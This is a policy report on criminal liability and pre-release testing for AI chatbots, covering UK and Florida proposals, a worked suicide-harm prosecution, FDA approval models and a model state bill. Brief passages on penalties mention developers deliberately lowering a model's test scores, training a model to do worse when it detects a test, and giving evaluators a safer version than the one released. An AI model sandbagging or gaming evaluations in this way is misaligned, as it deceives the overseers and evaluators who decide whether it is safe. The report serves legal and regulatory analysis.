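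Under Kidron's proposal, company officers would have been liable only if the offence happened with their consent or connivance. It left out neglect, the easiest ground to prove under Britain's workplace safety offence. Read literally, it would have made an engineer who helped create the chatbot guilty unless he proved a defence, while prosecutors would have had to prove that a director knew about the offence.

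The drafting also contained a mistake. A risk assessment for a companion chatbot would have been adequate only if it ensured that the chatbot used language suggesting that the relationship "is or should be exclusive", when the drafters surely meant the opposite. Such mistakes are common in amendments, but this one was serious because it would have helped to define a crime carrying five years in prison.

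The House of Commons rejected the chatbot amendments on 14 April. The government wanted to extend the Online Safety Act to chatbots instead, and offered Parliament a progress report by the end of 2026. Kidron said in the final debate, according to Hansard, that she had been met with "process, not action". She had earlier complained that enforcement of the Act had produced a single fine of £55,000, but Ofcom had also fined the pornography company AVS Group £1 million in December 2025 for inadequate age checks. On 16 April the Lords voted by 121 to 115 not to insist on the amendments, according to the UK Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill* (2026).

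The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* became law on 29 April with narrower offences. Osborne Clarke's *Tandem laws expand UK online safety regime* (2026) says it is now a crime to make or supply a tool for generating child sexual abuse images or fake intimate images of real people. Both individuals and companies can be guilty. The law firm Clyde & Co's summary, *The Crime and Policing Act 2026*, lists an offence of making available chatbots that generate prohibited content, but the parliamentary record shows that Kidron's version fell.

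### Florida's investigation and proposal

Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, is investigating whether existing criminal law applies to OpenAI. His office says the man accused of killing two people at Florida State University in April 2025 had asked ChatGPT about firearms, ammunition and when the campus would be busy. Uthmeier said that if the chatbot were a person, it would face a charge as "a principal in first degree murder", according to RPC's *Legislative proposal to criminalise unsafe AI chatbots* (2026).

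In Florida, someone who helps or advises a killer can be a principal to the crime, but only if they intend it to happen. No court has recognised intent in a chatbot, so a prosecutor would have to prove that someone who works for the company had that intent. FOX 13's *Florida AG proposes criminal penalties for AI companies over chatbot crimes* (2026) reports that investigators are examining what executives knew about ChatGPT's behaviour and what they intended by certain designs.

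On 8 September 2026 Uthmeier proposed a law that could cover any business that owns, controls or distributes an AI system. The penalties would include fines, payments to victims and a court-appointed monitor. They could also include suspending the company's activity in Florida, according to WUWF's *AG Uthmeier seeks new penalties for chatbot companies abetting crimes* (2026). A suspension would amount to a state shutdown order after a conviction.

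The Capitolist's *Uthmeier Pushes Legislation on Corporate Liability for AI-Assisted Crimes* (2026) pointed out that Uthmeier had not yet published a bill or explained what a company must have known or intended. The knowledge or intent requirement is the hardest part to write. Since 1909, American companies have been criminally liable for crimes that employees commit in the course of their work and at least partly for the company's benefit. Just Security's *Artificial Guilt*, a guide for lawyers, suggests that courts may come to ask the same questions about AI agents. But that rule would not help Uthmeier much, because advising a gunman brings the company no benefit. If Florida dropped the benefit requirement and required no proof of fault, a company could be guilty even after taking every reasonable precaution.

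For now, Florida's only case against an executive is civil. In June Uthmeier sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, alleging that the company had misrepresented ChatGPT's safety. Rohrer (2026), in *AG Uthmeier seeks to prevent OpenAI development with new filing*, reported a further filing in that case at the end of September.

Federal prosecutors have signalled less interest. In August 2025 Matthew Galeotti, then acting head of the Justice Department's criminal division, said that "merely writing code, without ill-intent, is not a crime". He was talking about cryptocurrency software, but Just Security expects the department to apply the same approach to AI.

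### Decades in prison

The Center for AI Policy's 2024 model bill would have imprisoned individuals for much longer. It proposed a federal agency that would issue permits for training and releasing advanced AI systems. The blogger thezvi, in *RTFB*, lists its felonies, which carried 10 to 25 years:

- defying an emergency order;
- training a system after the agency had refused a permit;
- knowingly breaking a permit's conditions;
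- knowingly lying in an application, or fraudulently promising safety precautions.

Each of these offences was a specific act done knowingly, and none required a disaster. The grading was odd, though. Training without applying for a permit was only a misdemeanour, with a maximum sentence of about a year, so a developer who expected a refusal had a reason not to apply. Deliberately lowering a system's test scores to avoid scrutiny was also a misdemeanour, although thezvi argued with good reason that this is another way of lying on the application.

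A Tennessee bill filed for the 2026 session, SB 1493, combines long prison sentences with a much vaguer offence. As introduced, the bill would make knowingly training an AI system to encourage suicide a Class A felony, which carries 15 to 60 years. The same penalty would apply to training one to provide emotional support through open-ended conversation, which most popular chatbots already do.

### A worked prosecution

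Suppose a company's testers send a new chatbot 1,000 messages from simulated suicidal users, and it mishandles 20 of them. It fails to mention a crisis line in 15 cases, changes the subject in four, and encourages the user in one. The head of product reads the results and approves the release. Two months later a 16-year-old user dies by suicide, and the chat log contains replies like those the testers had flagged.

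A prosecution that had to prove **intent** would almost certainly fail. The prosecutor would need evidence that the executive wanted users to harm themselves, when she probably just wanted to launch on time. Juries can infer intent from a business model, as they did with executives of Backpage, a website that carried prostitution advertisements. Its staff had rewritten advertisements to disguise what they were selling and coached customers on getting past the site's moderators. By contrast, federal prosecutors dropped their case against FedEx four days into its trial in 2016. They had accused the company of shipping drugs for illegal online pharmacies despite repeated warnings, but FedEx gave those pharmacies the same service as everyone else. A company that offers a general-purpose chatbot looks much more like FedEx, unless it advertises the chatbot to suicidal teenagers as a companion that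 won't call for help.

Some offences require **knowledge** of a specific fact. Under the GUARD Act, the executive must know that the chatbot "solicits, induces, or coerces minors" to commit suicide. Failing to mention a crisis line is not soliciting, so 19 of the 20 failures would probably not count. The prosecutor would need the remaining transcript and proof that the executive had seen it. A summary reporting a "98% pass rate" would not be enough. The defence would argue that one reply in 1,000 could be a fluke and that the simulated user's age was never specified. The prosecutor would not have to prove that the chatbot caused the death, because the crime is complete once the company releases the chatbot.

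**Recklessness** is the most promising charge if the executive understood the risk. An American prosecutor usually has to prove that she consciously disregarded a substantial and unjustifiable risk, and that doing so was a gross departure from how a law-abiding person would behave. Whether the risk was justifiable depends on the alternative. Suppose users send the company's chatbots 100,000 suicidal messages a week.

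| Situation at release | Mishandled messages a week | Effect on the case |
|---|---|---|
| The new chatbot replaces one that fails 5% of the time | Falls from 5,000 to 2,000 | Release makes users safer, so the charge probably fails |
| The company had no chatbot before | Rises from 0 to 2,000 | Depends on the chatbot's benefits and on what users would do without it |
| Engineers offer a two-week fix that cuts failures to 0.5%, and the executive refuses it | 2,000 instead of 500 | The charge is strong if the refusal is in writing |

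The same test result could support a conviction or an acquittal. The prosecutor's best evidence would be an email in which the executive turned down a fix. Even then, juries can be reluctant to convict. In 1980 an Indiana jury acquitted Ford of reckless homicide after three people died in a Pinto whose fuel tank caught fire, although prosecutors argued that the company had known of the defect and put cost savings first. By contrast, Marjorie Knoller was convicted of murder in California when her dog killed a neighbour after about 30 earlier incidents and repeated warnings. Just Security concludes that an AI developer would face a real risk of conviction only after ignoring similarly specific warnings.

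**Neglect** is easier to prove, because a prosecutor would only have to show that the executive's job included safety and that the test results should have prompted her to ask more questions. But it is hard to decide what a competent executive would have done. Builders have written standards for scaffolding, while AI companies have no agreed limit on how often a chatbot may mishandle suicidal messages, and a 2% failure rate might be the best in the industry. An offence modelled on British workplace law would also require the company to have committed an offence first. If no law forbids releasing a chatbot with a 2% failure rate, the executive has not neglected a legal duty.

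A **false certification** charge would require a law making the executive sign a statement about the chatbot's safety tests. If she read results showing serious failures and then certified that there were none, the prosecutor could compare her statement with the results. If she accurately reported a 2% failure rate, she would be innocent of this offence, however bad her decision to release the chatbot was. The statement would need to contain numbers, because an executive who certifies that the chatbot has "reasonable safeguards" can nearly always claim to have believed it.

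### Did the chatbot cause the death?

If the offence requires a death, the prosecutor must also prove causation. In *Burrage v. United States* (2014), a heroin dealer's customer had died with several drugs in his body. The Supreme Court held that the government had to prove the customer would have lived without the heroin, not just that it had contributed to his death. In a case about a teenager's suicide, the teenager may also have been depressed, bullied or grieving, and the prosecutor would have to show that he would have survived if the chatbot had replied differently.

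Statistics alone are unlikely to prove this. If users who receive harmful replies are R times as likely to die as otherwise similar users, then

probability that the replies caused a given death = (R − 1) ÷ R.

Doubling the risk gives a probability of 50%, and 95% would require an R of 20. The formula also assumes that the two groups are otherwise alike, which is rarely true because the most distressed users tend to send the most messages and so receive the most bad replies. The prosecutor would therefore need evidence about this particular user, such as messages showing that he had decided to ask for help before the chatbot talked him out of it.

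The user's own decision can also stand in the way of a conviction. In *R v Kennedy* (2007), the House of Lords quashed the manslaughter conviction of a man who had prepared a syringe of heroin for another adult, because that adult had freely chosen to inject it. Courts are less likely to treat a suicidal child's choice as free. In 2019 the highest court in Massachusetts upheld the manslaughter conviction of Michelle Carter, who at 17 had pressed her suicidal boyfriend to go through with his suicide after he had changed his mind. Her words were enough to convict her, but unlike an executive whose company's chatbot encourages a suicide, she had chosen the words herself and knew whom she was talking to.

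The prosecutor would also have to prove that the executive's approval of a new version of the chatbot led to its reply. If the previous version would have given the same reply, approving the new one made no difference to the outcome.

### Behaviour that nobody designed

A chatbot generates its replies, including one that leads to a death, from patterns it learned in training. Nobody at the company writes them, and the same message can produce a different reply the next time. Just Security suggests that this unpredictability arguably shields developers from liability for crimes that require knowledge.

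That argument is weaker if the company has run tests, because the executive can then predict roughly 2,000 mishandled messages a week, even though she can't predict any single reply. The risk to a user also grows with each message. At a 2% failure rate, a user who sent 20 suicidal messages would have a 33% chance of getting at least one bad reply if failures were independent (1 − 0.98^20 ≈ 0.33).

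Even so, courts are reluctant to treat a statistical prediction as knowledge that somebody will die. A company that builds a long railway tunnel can be fairly sure that some workers will be injured. Courts judge its directors on whether they took proper precautions, which is a test of recklessness or neglect, rather than treating them as attackers. An AI offence should apply the same test, and should make clear that foreseeing a rate of harm is enough, even if the executive did not foresee the particular victim or reply.

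Prosecutors may also charge the person closest to the harm rather than the person most responsible for it. After a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, prosecutors found no basis for charging the company but charged the backup driver, who had been streaming a television programme. In a chatbot case, they might charge the engineer who last adjusted its safety settings.

### Decisions made by committee

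At a large company, one person rarely makes the release decision alone. The testers know about the 20 failures, a manager reduces them to one line on a slide, lawyers edit the slide, and a committee approves the launch. Each can truthfully say that someone else had the full picture.

Some American courts let prosecutors convict a company by adding together what different employees knew, but to convict an executive, prosecutors must prove what she herself knew. That requires emails, meeting notes or a colleague willing to testify. Britain's new Act makes a company guilty when a senior manager commits a crime within the scope of their authority, according to Clyde & Co, but it doesn't make the manager guilty of what the company did. One way to make an executive's knowledge easier to prove is to have a named officer sign each release decision and attach the full test results, because the officer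 could then hardly deny having received them.

### Defining "catastrophic harm"

The Pro-Human AI Declaration does not define "catastrophic harm". A criminal statute needs a numerical threshold, such as the AI Kill Switch Act's ten deaths or $100 million of economic damage. Several questions would remain even with a threshold.

The first question is whether separate harms can be added together to meet a legal threshold. A cyberattack that kills ten hospital patients in one night clearly meets a threshold of ten deaths. It is less clear that the deaths of ten chatbot users in different cities over two years would meet it. Counting those deaths together would make sense only if the same defect caused them, and the prosecutor would have to prove causation for each one.

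The statute also has to specify what the executive must have foreseen. If it requires her to have foreseen at least ten deaths, almost nobody would be guilty. If foreseeing one death is enough, her sentence depends partly on luck, because the same decision could kill one person or a hundred. Basing the offence on creating a serious risk of mass death would make luck matter less and let prosecutors act sooner. But they would then have to prove how large the risk was, even though the deaths never happened, and expert witnesses would disagree about it.

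Economic damage is harder to define than deaths. A faulty model could wipe $100 million off a company's market value in an afternoon, and the shares could recover the next day. A criminal threshold should therefore count physical damage, repair costs and stolen money, but not market losses.

### The incentive not to look

In the worked example, the test report is the prosecutor's most important exhibit. A rival that released an equally dangerous chatbot without testing it would be much harder to prosecute, so an offence based on knowledge can punish the more careful company. Executives could also ask for results by telephone, or have lawyers commission the tests and claim the results are confidential.

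Under the doctrine of wilful blindness, courts treat people as knowing a fact if they believed it was probably true and deliberately avoided confirming it. This only partly solves the problem of proving knowledge, because an executive who never asked for a test may not have been deliberately avoiding the result.

Kidron's amendments dealt with this better than the GUARD Act does. They made failing to assess the risks a crime, and a company could not use the reasonable-steps defence without a written assessment. Companies would still be tempted to run an easy test and file a reassuring report. Lawmakers could reduce that temptation by having someone outside the company choose the tests. They could also bar prosecutors from using a bad result as their main evidence if the company reported it promptly and fixed the problem before release. That protection would sometimes let a guilty executive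 escape, but it would give companies a reason to look for problems.

### Offences with a clear forbidden act

Many of these problems disappear if the crime is a specific act instead of a bad outcome. Parliament made roughly this choice in April 2026, when it rejected the broad chatbot offences but made it a crime to disobey an Ofcom decision about intimate images. *UK lawmakers back liability for tech execs, scale back AI chatbots proposal* (Figueiredo, 2026) reported that MPs supported exposing senior executives to this kind of liability. The company receives written instructions before anyone can be prosecuted. An AI statute could contain four offences of this type.

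| Forbidden act | State of mind | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Defying a shutdown order | Knew of the order and chose not to obey | Proof of delivery, server logs |
| Lying to an evaluator, or hiding test results from one | Knew that the information was false or incomplete | The company's own results beside what it sent |
| Failing to run required tests or keep the records | Neglect | The missing records |
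| Releasing a system that failed a required test | Knew of the failure | The results and the signed approval |

The AI Kill Switch Act already provides for orders, but it punishes defiance only with fines on the company. A criminal clause could apply to an officer the company had named in advance, as one in the Online Safety Act does for information notices. The officer would be guilty if she received the order and did not take the steps within her power by the deadline. The limit to steps within her power matters because developers cannot control some copies of their models. The clause should also require her to obey while the company challenges the order in court, unless a judge suspends it. Otherwise, any executive could claim she believed the order was unlawful.

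Lying to a government evaluator is already a federal crime in many cases, punishable by up to five years in prison. The law on false statements covers matters within the federal government's jurisdiction, so it may not cover lies to a private evaluator that a company hires or that state law requires. A new offence should cover lies to both government and private evaluators. It should also cover giving an evaluator a safer version of the model than the one the company releases, and training a model to do worse when it detects a test. Ordinary mistakes and honest disagreements about what a result means should be exempt.

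Penalties could then increase with fault. Missing records might bring a fine or a ban on running an AI company, while knowingly defying an order during an emergency could justify several years in prison. The Center for AI Policy's 10-year minimum seems excessive for a false statement that harmed nobody, and it might make juries less willing to convict.

The executive in the worked example would not be guilty of any of the first three offences if she ordered proper tests, reported the 2% honestly and received no order to stop. She could still be guilty of the fourth, but only if a law set a pass mark and gave somebody the authority to decide whether 2% is good enough.

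## How does drug approval work, and which parts fit chatbots?

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sets the standard that medicines must meet to be approved in the United States. Its methods are the obvious model for a law that tests chatbots "like drugs", but only some of those methods suit software.

### Testing a drug in people

A company studies a new drug in the laboratory and in animals. Before giving it to people, the company must send the FDA the animal results, details of how it makes the drug and a plan for each human study. The agency has 30 days to review the application. If volunteers would face an unreasonable risk, it can impose a clinical hold, which delays or stops the study. Holds are rare, according to the FDA's *Step 3*, a public guide to clinical research, and reviewers more often suggest improvements. A chatbot company needs no such permission to try a new version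 on its users.

Trials in people then go through three phases. The figures below come from the same guide.

| Phase | Participants | Typical length | Main purpose | Share of drugs that go on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 to 100 healthy volunteers or patients | Several months | Find a tolerable dose and the immediate side effects | About 70% |
| 2 | Up to several hundred patients | Several months to 2 years | Learn more about side effects and look for signs of benefit | About 33% |
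| 3 | 300 to 3,000 patients | 1 to 4 years | Find out whether the drug works, and detect less common side effects | 25–30% |

Multiplying the figures in the last column gives 6–7%, so about one in 15 drugs that enter human testing gets through all three phases. The FDA's phase 3 figure looks too low. In industry data for 2011 to 2020, more than half of drugs succeeded in phase 3, but a smaller share reached that phase than in the FDA's figures, so the overall success rate was similar, at about 8%.

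Drug development, from discovery to approval, typically takes 10 to 15 years and costs $868 million to $1.2 billion per approved drug, according to The CRC Toolkit's *What Is Clinical Research*. A 2025 study of 38 drugs by the research organisation RAND estimated the median cost at $708 million, after allowing for failed drugs and the cost of tying up money for years. A few extremely expensive drugs raised the average to $1.3 billion.

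### What counts as proof

Since 1962, companies have had to provide "substantial evidence" from adequate and well-controlled studies that a drug works. In a controlled study, researchers compare patients who take the drug with similar patients who take a placebo or another treatment, usually assigning patients to the groups at random. The FDA long interpreted "substantial evidence" to mean two such studies, according to STAT's *FDA to lower number of trials required for approval of drugs*.

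In 1997 Congress allowed the FDA to accept one trial plus confirmatory evidence, such as animal studies or data on related drugs. More than half of the 49 new medicines that reached the market in 2020 had only one pivotal trial, BioPharma Dive reports. Prasad and Makary (2026), two of the FDA's leaders at the time, then made this the normal standard in *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval*. Gibson Dunn's *One and Done* describes this as a change in policy, not law, so future leaders could reverse it. In June the agency issued draft guidance, which Arnold & Porter's *FDA Issues Revised Draft Guidance on Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness* (2026) interprets as widening the circumstances in which one trial is enough.

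Requiring a second trial greatly reduces the risk of approving a useless drug. By convention, such a drug has about a 2.5% chance, or one in 40, of appearing beneficial in a single trial. Its chance of passing two independent trials is 0.025 × 0.025, or about one in 1,600. Confirmatory evidence alongside a single trial can close much of that gap if it is good, but little if it is weak. The consumer group Public Citizen objected that Prasad and Makary had predicted a surge in drug development without citing any evidence. Anyone modeling a chatbot law on drug approval would have to decide which version of the drug standard to copy.

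### Benefit, risk and the label

FDA reviewers weigh a drug's benefits against its risks for a stated use, called an indication. Severe nausea may be acceptable in a drug that treats cancer but not in one that treats mild headaches. The agency usually aims to decide within ten months of accepting an application, or six months for a priority drug. It also approves the label, which gives the indication, the dose and the warnings. Doctors may prescribe the drug for other uses, but the company may not promote those uses.

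The declaration calls for tests for "increased suicidal ideation" but does not mention benefits. A law that banned any product with that effect would have banned the antidepressant fluoxetine (Prozac) for children. In 2004 the FDA pooled 24 antidepressant trials involving more than 4,400 children and teenagers. About 4% of those taking the drugs had suicidal thoughts or behaviour, compared with 2% of those on placebo, and none died by suicide. The agency put its most serious type of warning on the labels but kept fluoxetine available for depressed children, because trials had shown that it helped and untreated depression is also dangerous.

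### After approval

Even a large trial can miss a rare side effect. If a drug harms one patient in 10,000, a trial that gives it to 3,000 people has a 26% chance of including at least one case (1 − 0.9999^3000 ≈ 0.26). The FDA therefore collects reports of suspected side effects after approval and can require further studies. Merck began selling the painkiller Vioxx in 1999 and withdrew it in 2004, after a trial found that it raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes. About 20 million Americans had taken it by then.

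The FDA can withdraw a drug's approval itself, normally after offering the company a hearing. If a drug poses an imminent hazard, the Secretary of Health and Human Services can suspend the approval immediately and hold the hearing afterwards. A secretary has used this power once, against the diabetes drug phenformin in 1977. The AI Kill Switch Act gives officials no such emergency power.

### The medical-device routes

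American law classifies software that diagnoses or treats disease as a medical device. Device rules suit chatbots better than drug rules do, because the required evidence varies with the risk and companies can get some changes approved in advance.

The FDA puts devices into three classes. Most Class I devices, such as bandages, need no review before sale. The riskiest devices, such as pacemakers, are in Class III and generally need premarket approval, which requires the company to show that the device is safe and effective. Most devices that the FDA reviews are in Class II and take an easier route called 510(k) clearance, in which the company shows that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on sale. If no such device exists and the risk is low to moderate, the company can make a De Novo request. A device authorised that way can serve as the comparison for later ones.

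The maker of the first authorised AI therapist might therefore have to run a large trial, while competitors could offer less evidence by arguing that their chatbots were equivalent. Equivalence is much harder to judge for two chatbots than for two blood-pressure cuffs, because a small difference in training can change how a chatbot answers a suicidal user. According to the FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025), Diana Zuckerman, who runs a health research centre, told the agency's advisers that 510(k) review was inappropriate for these products and that the agency should require randomised trials.

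Device law also allows for frequent updates through a predetermined change control plan. The company describes in its original application the changes it expects to make, their limits and how it will test them. If the FDA agrees, the company can make those changes without applying again. A chatbot's plan might allow any new version that handles a set of crisis conversations at least as well as the authorised one, but require a new application before the chatbot starts diagnosing people. The agency would have to keep some of the conversations secret so that the company couldn't train the chatbot specifically to handle them.

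### Why a general chatbot is mostly outside the FDA's authority

A chatbot is a medical device only if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent a disease, or to affect the body in some other way. The FDA's *Generative Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Digital Mental Health Medical Devices* (2025), a briefing for its advisers, explains that the company's statements, the product's design and the circumstances of its distribution can all show this intent. Congress has excluded from the definition software that encourages a healthy lifestyle and is unrelated to disease. The FDA also chooses not to enforce the rules for some low-risk devices, such as an app that teaches psychiatric patients a coping "skill of the day".

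OpenAI and Anthropic offer ChatGPT and Claude as general assistants, so the FDA does not review them, even though many people use them for emotional support. In a study that MedTech Dive cites, nearly a quarter of people who used language models said they had used one for mental health. If OpenAI advertised ChatGPT as a treatment for depression, the same software could become a medical device.

This gives companies a reason to avoid health claims. A company that runs a trial and advertises its chatbot as a treatment needs the FDA's authorisation, while a competitor can sell a very similar product as a wellness companion without it. Slingshot AI offers an app called Ash for stress and relationship problems and tells users that it cannot diagnose them. Its representative told the FDA's advisers that existing guidance was enough for such low-risk products. Zuckerman argued that vulnerable users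 can move quickly from a mild problem to a crisis, which is a good reason not to base the rules on how a chatbot is marketed.

The patient group Generation Patient wants the FDA to regulate AI companions as medical devices. The agency could try to do this under current law by relying on how a companion is designed and distributed. Companies would reply that being able to foresee a medical use doesn't mean they intended one. It would be more reliable for Congress to require testing regardless of what a company says its chatbot is for.

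### What the FDA and its advisers have said

By September 2026 the FDA had authorised more than 1,500 devices with an AI component, but none that used generative AI, the kind that writes text or creates images. As of November 2025, it had authorised no AI devices for mental health.

That month, the agency asked its Digital Health Advisory Committee about a hypothetical AI therapist that doctors would prescribe to adults with major depression. The advisers thought it could help people who had no access to a therapist, particularly in rural areas. They wanted trials to measure how often it missed signs of danger and whether patients improved in their daily lives as well as on a depression questionnaire. The FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2025) adds that labels should carry crisis information and warnings about overuse.

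The agency then asked about selling the therapy chatbot without a prescription, letting it diagnose people by itself and using it for several conditions. Some committee members seemed shocked by the questions, according to *FDA questions on genAI-enabled chatbots raise concerns from expert panel* (Craven, 2025). The committee considered all these versions much riskier, and wanted large trials run by specialists before children used even the prescription version.

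The advisers also doubted that a waiting list was a good comparison. People on a waiting list know they are getting nothing, so a chatbot can look effective just because it gives its users some attention. Dartmouth's trial of the Therabot chatbot used a waiting list and found strong improvements in depression, anxiety and eating-disorder symptoms. Staff also checked every message in near real time and stepped in when necessary, so the trial is promising evidence for a supervised chatbot but not for an app that people use alone.

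The FDA's August 2026 discussion paper on generative AI in medical devices proposes judging risk by how independently the software acts and how serious a wrong answer would be. According to *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026), companies would test such devices somewhat as medical schools test doctors. The software would first answer standard test questions. It might then talk to actors playing patients, or run in a clinic without its answers affecting anyone's care.

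The FDA is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty before release in exchange for closer monitoring afterwards. Lenz, who advises device companies, writes that the agency has suggested this trade before but has been reluctant to make it. Zuckerman doubts that an understaffed agency could monitor products that keep changing. Nicholas Jacobson, who led the Therabot work, suggested that developers do the continuous testing themselves and that the FDA audit how they do it.

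These ideas are far from becoming rules for ChatGPT. The FDA states on its web page for *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* that the paper changes no policy and does not address whether the agency has the legal authority to implement them. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) estimates that formal policy could take several months or years. It also notes that the FDA would evaluate the finished device, not the general model inside it. If a company built an AI therapist on Claude, the FDA would review the therapist, and Anthropic could choose whether to send the agency information about Claude.

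Meanwhile, the FDA is letting some products reach patients sooner through its TEMPO pilot, in which it can waive premarket authorisation while companies collect data on how their devices perform. One participant, Limbic, has an AI voice agent that gives 20-minute therapy sessions by telephone to people on Medicare, the federal health insurance programme mainly for older Americans. Clinicians oversee the sessions, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Limbic selected to FDA pilot*. Waiving authorisation is almost the opposite of what the declaration asks for, but the pilot should produce evidence that nobody has about unregulated chatbots.

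### Drugs and chatbots compared

| Feature | Prescription drug | General chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Product | The same molecule for years | New versions every few months, with smaller changes in between |
| Use | A named condition in a defined group of patients | Anything a user types |
| Dose | The label and the doctor set it | The user decides, from one message to hundreds a day |
| Benefit | Researchers measure it against a comparison group | It varies by task, and companies rarely measure effects on health |
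| Evidence after release | Doctors and patients report some of the harm | The company can log conversations but may not learn what happened to the user |
| Withdrawal | Pharmacies and patients have to return or discard the pills | The company can cut off hosted access within hours |
| Burden of proof | The company must show benefit before sale | Victims or the government must usually show harm after release |

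Requiring full trials for every version would be the worst part of drug law to copy. In the example from the discussion of recklessness, a new chatbot cut mishandled suicidal messages from 5,000 a week to 2,000. Waiting six months for approval would mean 78,000 more mishandled messages than releasing it immediately. A pre-agreed plan would avoid most of that delay, because the company could release the new version as soon as it passed the agreed tests.

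An agency also couldn't judge a chatbot's benefits and risks for every use. It could instead approve how the chatbot behaves in a few dangerous situations, such as when a user mentions suicide or shows signs of delusion. The tests would have to include very long conversations, since no doctor limits how long people use a chatbot. To assess benefit, the agency could compare the chatbot with the version it replaces or with having no chatbot. These questions would be narrower than the ones the FDA asks about a drug and much quicker to answer.

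The burden of proof is the easiest part to transfer. A statute could bar a company from offering its chatbot to the public until the company has shown that the chatbot meets a published standard. If the results were missing or ambiguous, the company would have to wait, whereas today missing results usually help the company.

### The case for an approval agency

Supporters of approval argue that it makes companies produce evidence they would otherwise have no reason to collect. The AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) contrasts approval with fines, which large technology companies can treat as a budget item. They could also budget for the fines in the AI Kill Switch Act, but being unable to sell a product would cost them much more.

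The history of medicine also supports checking products before sale. A 1906 law let the government punish sellers of mislabelled remedies, and Noema's *We Need An FDA For Artificial Intelligence* reports that Clark Stanley, who sold fake snake oil, was fined just $20. In 1937 a liquid antibiotic containing a poisonous solvent killed more than 100 people. Its maker had not tested it for safety, and no law required it to until Congress passed one the following year.

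### The case against, with replies

The oldest objection to drug approval is delay. The economist Sam Peltzman estimated in 1973 that the 1962 law had cut the number of new drugs by more than half. Fewer new drugs were appearing in other countries too, so the law explains only part of the fall, and some of the missing drugs probably didn't work. Reviews became much faster after 1992, when Congress let the FDA charge companies fees and hire more staff. More funding can therefore reduce delay, but chatbots change so quickly that even a well-funded agency would need something like pre-agreed plans.

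Approval can also protect large companies from smaller competitors, because large companies can more easily afford the tests. Woebot, a therapy chatbot that mostly used scripted replies, closed in June 2025, and its founder, Alison Darcy, largely blamed the cost and difficulty of meeting the FDA's requirements. General chatbots that had met no such requirements stayed on sale. Publicly funded testing centres would be a better solution than exempting small companies, whose chatbots can be just as dangerous to their users. A speaker at the FDA's advisory meeting said that shared facilities of this kind were already emerging in the European Union.

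Critics also expect regulators to be too cautious, because an official who approves a harmful product may face a hearing in Congress, while the people who would have benefited from a delayed product rarely know it. Setting deadlines and publishing the reasons for refusals reduces this problem. The FDA is also sometimes too lenient. In 2021 it approved the Alzheimer's drug Aduhelm although none of its outside advisers had voted that the evidence showed a benefit, and the manufacturer dropped the drug three years later.

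Approval also requires a defined product and some idea of what could go wrong. In *An FDA for AI?* (2024), Carpenter, a leading scholar of the FDA, and Ezell conclude that simply copying drug approval would suit the most advanced AI models badly, partly because it is hard to say what the product is and because the possible harms are so uncertain. These objections apply fully to bills that would require approval for frontier models, but less to a chatbot's replies to suicidal users, where the danger is known and testers can at least see what the chatbot writes.

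The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argued in July 2026 that Washington had already created something like an FDA for AI without saying so. The government had held back models from Anthropic and OpenAI, and outsiders did not know what would make them safe enough to release. That is a fair criticism of secret standards, but an AI agency could publish guidance on the evidence it expects, as the FDA does.

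Approval can make it harder for victims to sue. Michael Abrams of Public Citizen warned the FDA's advisers that companies could use an authorisation to shield themselves from liability. This has happened with medical devices. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held that premarket approval blocked a patient's state-law claims over a catheter that had burst in his artery. Congress could prevent this for chatbots by stating in the statute that approval is no defence to a lawsuit.

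## What would a chatbot testing law require?

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) has written a model state bill, the Safe AI for Kids Act, that keeps the right to sue. It makes a company liable for injuries its chatbot causes, even if the chatbot passed every test and the company took all reasonable care. The bill also requires an outside evaluator to certify a chatbot before the company may release it, much as a new drug needs approval before it can be sold.

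The Future of Life Institute published the bill on 24 July 2026, after most state legislatures had finished their work for the year. No state appears to have introduced it yet. In its one-page case for the bill, the institute argues that children should not be the "first real-world test subjects" for powerful AI. The bill's endorsers include Megan Garcia, whose 14-year-old son died by suicide in 2024 after months of conversations with a Character.AI chatbot.

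### What the model bill requires

Evaluators would have to test each chatbot for at least five categories of harm to minors:

- mental-health harms, including suicidal thoughts, eating disorders, substance use, emotional dependency and grooming;
- physical harm to the child or to others, including self-harm, violence and child sexual abuse material;
- harmful data practices, such as how the company collects, keeps and uses children's conversations;
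- features and design that are wrong for the child's age;
- financial exploitation, including manipulative or deceptive selling.

A state agency would write the standards for each category and review them at least once a year. It would keep a roster of at least five evaluators and assign one to each company, so companies could not choose their own. Companies would pay fees, scaled to their size, into a state fund that pays the evaluators. Testing would include attempts to make the chatbot misbehave and conversations in which scripted or AI-generated users pose as children of different ages. Some of these conversations would have to be long, as real ones often are. The agency would publish the evaluators' reports, and each chatbot would need a new evaluation at least every 12 months.

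The worked prosecution left open who decides whether a 2% failure rate is good enough. Under the bill, the agency sets the standard and the evaluator applies it. But the bill sets no deadline for the evaluator and provides no way for a company to appeal if it fails.

The Pro-Human AI Declaration calls for testing of all chatbots. The bill's definition covers any conversational AI system open to the general public, although its long title mentions only those "foreseeably used by minors". Nearly every public chatbot would therefore need a certificate, including one that only tells customers when a plumber is available. The tests cover only harm to minors, so a chatbot that made an adult's delusions worse could pass, although worsening mental illness is on the declaration's list. A state that adopted the bill could exempt simple customer-service chatbots and add distressed adults to the simulated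 users.

### Certification before the standards exist

If a state passed the bill in spring 2027, it would take effect on 1 January 2028. The agency would then have 180 days, until 29 June, to publish its standards. But companies with chatbots already in use would have to submit them for evaluation within three months, by 1 April. For the next 89 days, evaluators might have no standards to measure those chatbots against.

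From 1 January, no company could release a new chatbot without a certificate that it meets the standards. This would in effect ban new chatbots until the standards came out and an evaluator had applied them. If the agency took its full 180 days and each evaluation took a month, the ban would last about seven months. It would harm newcomers most, since established companies could keep offering their old chatbots. Governor Newsom vetoed a California chatbot bill in 2025 partly because he feared it would unintentionally ban these products for minors, and other governors might react the same way to this one.

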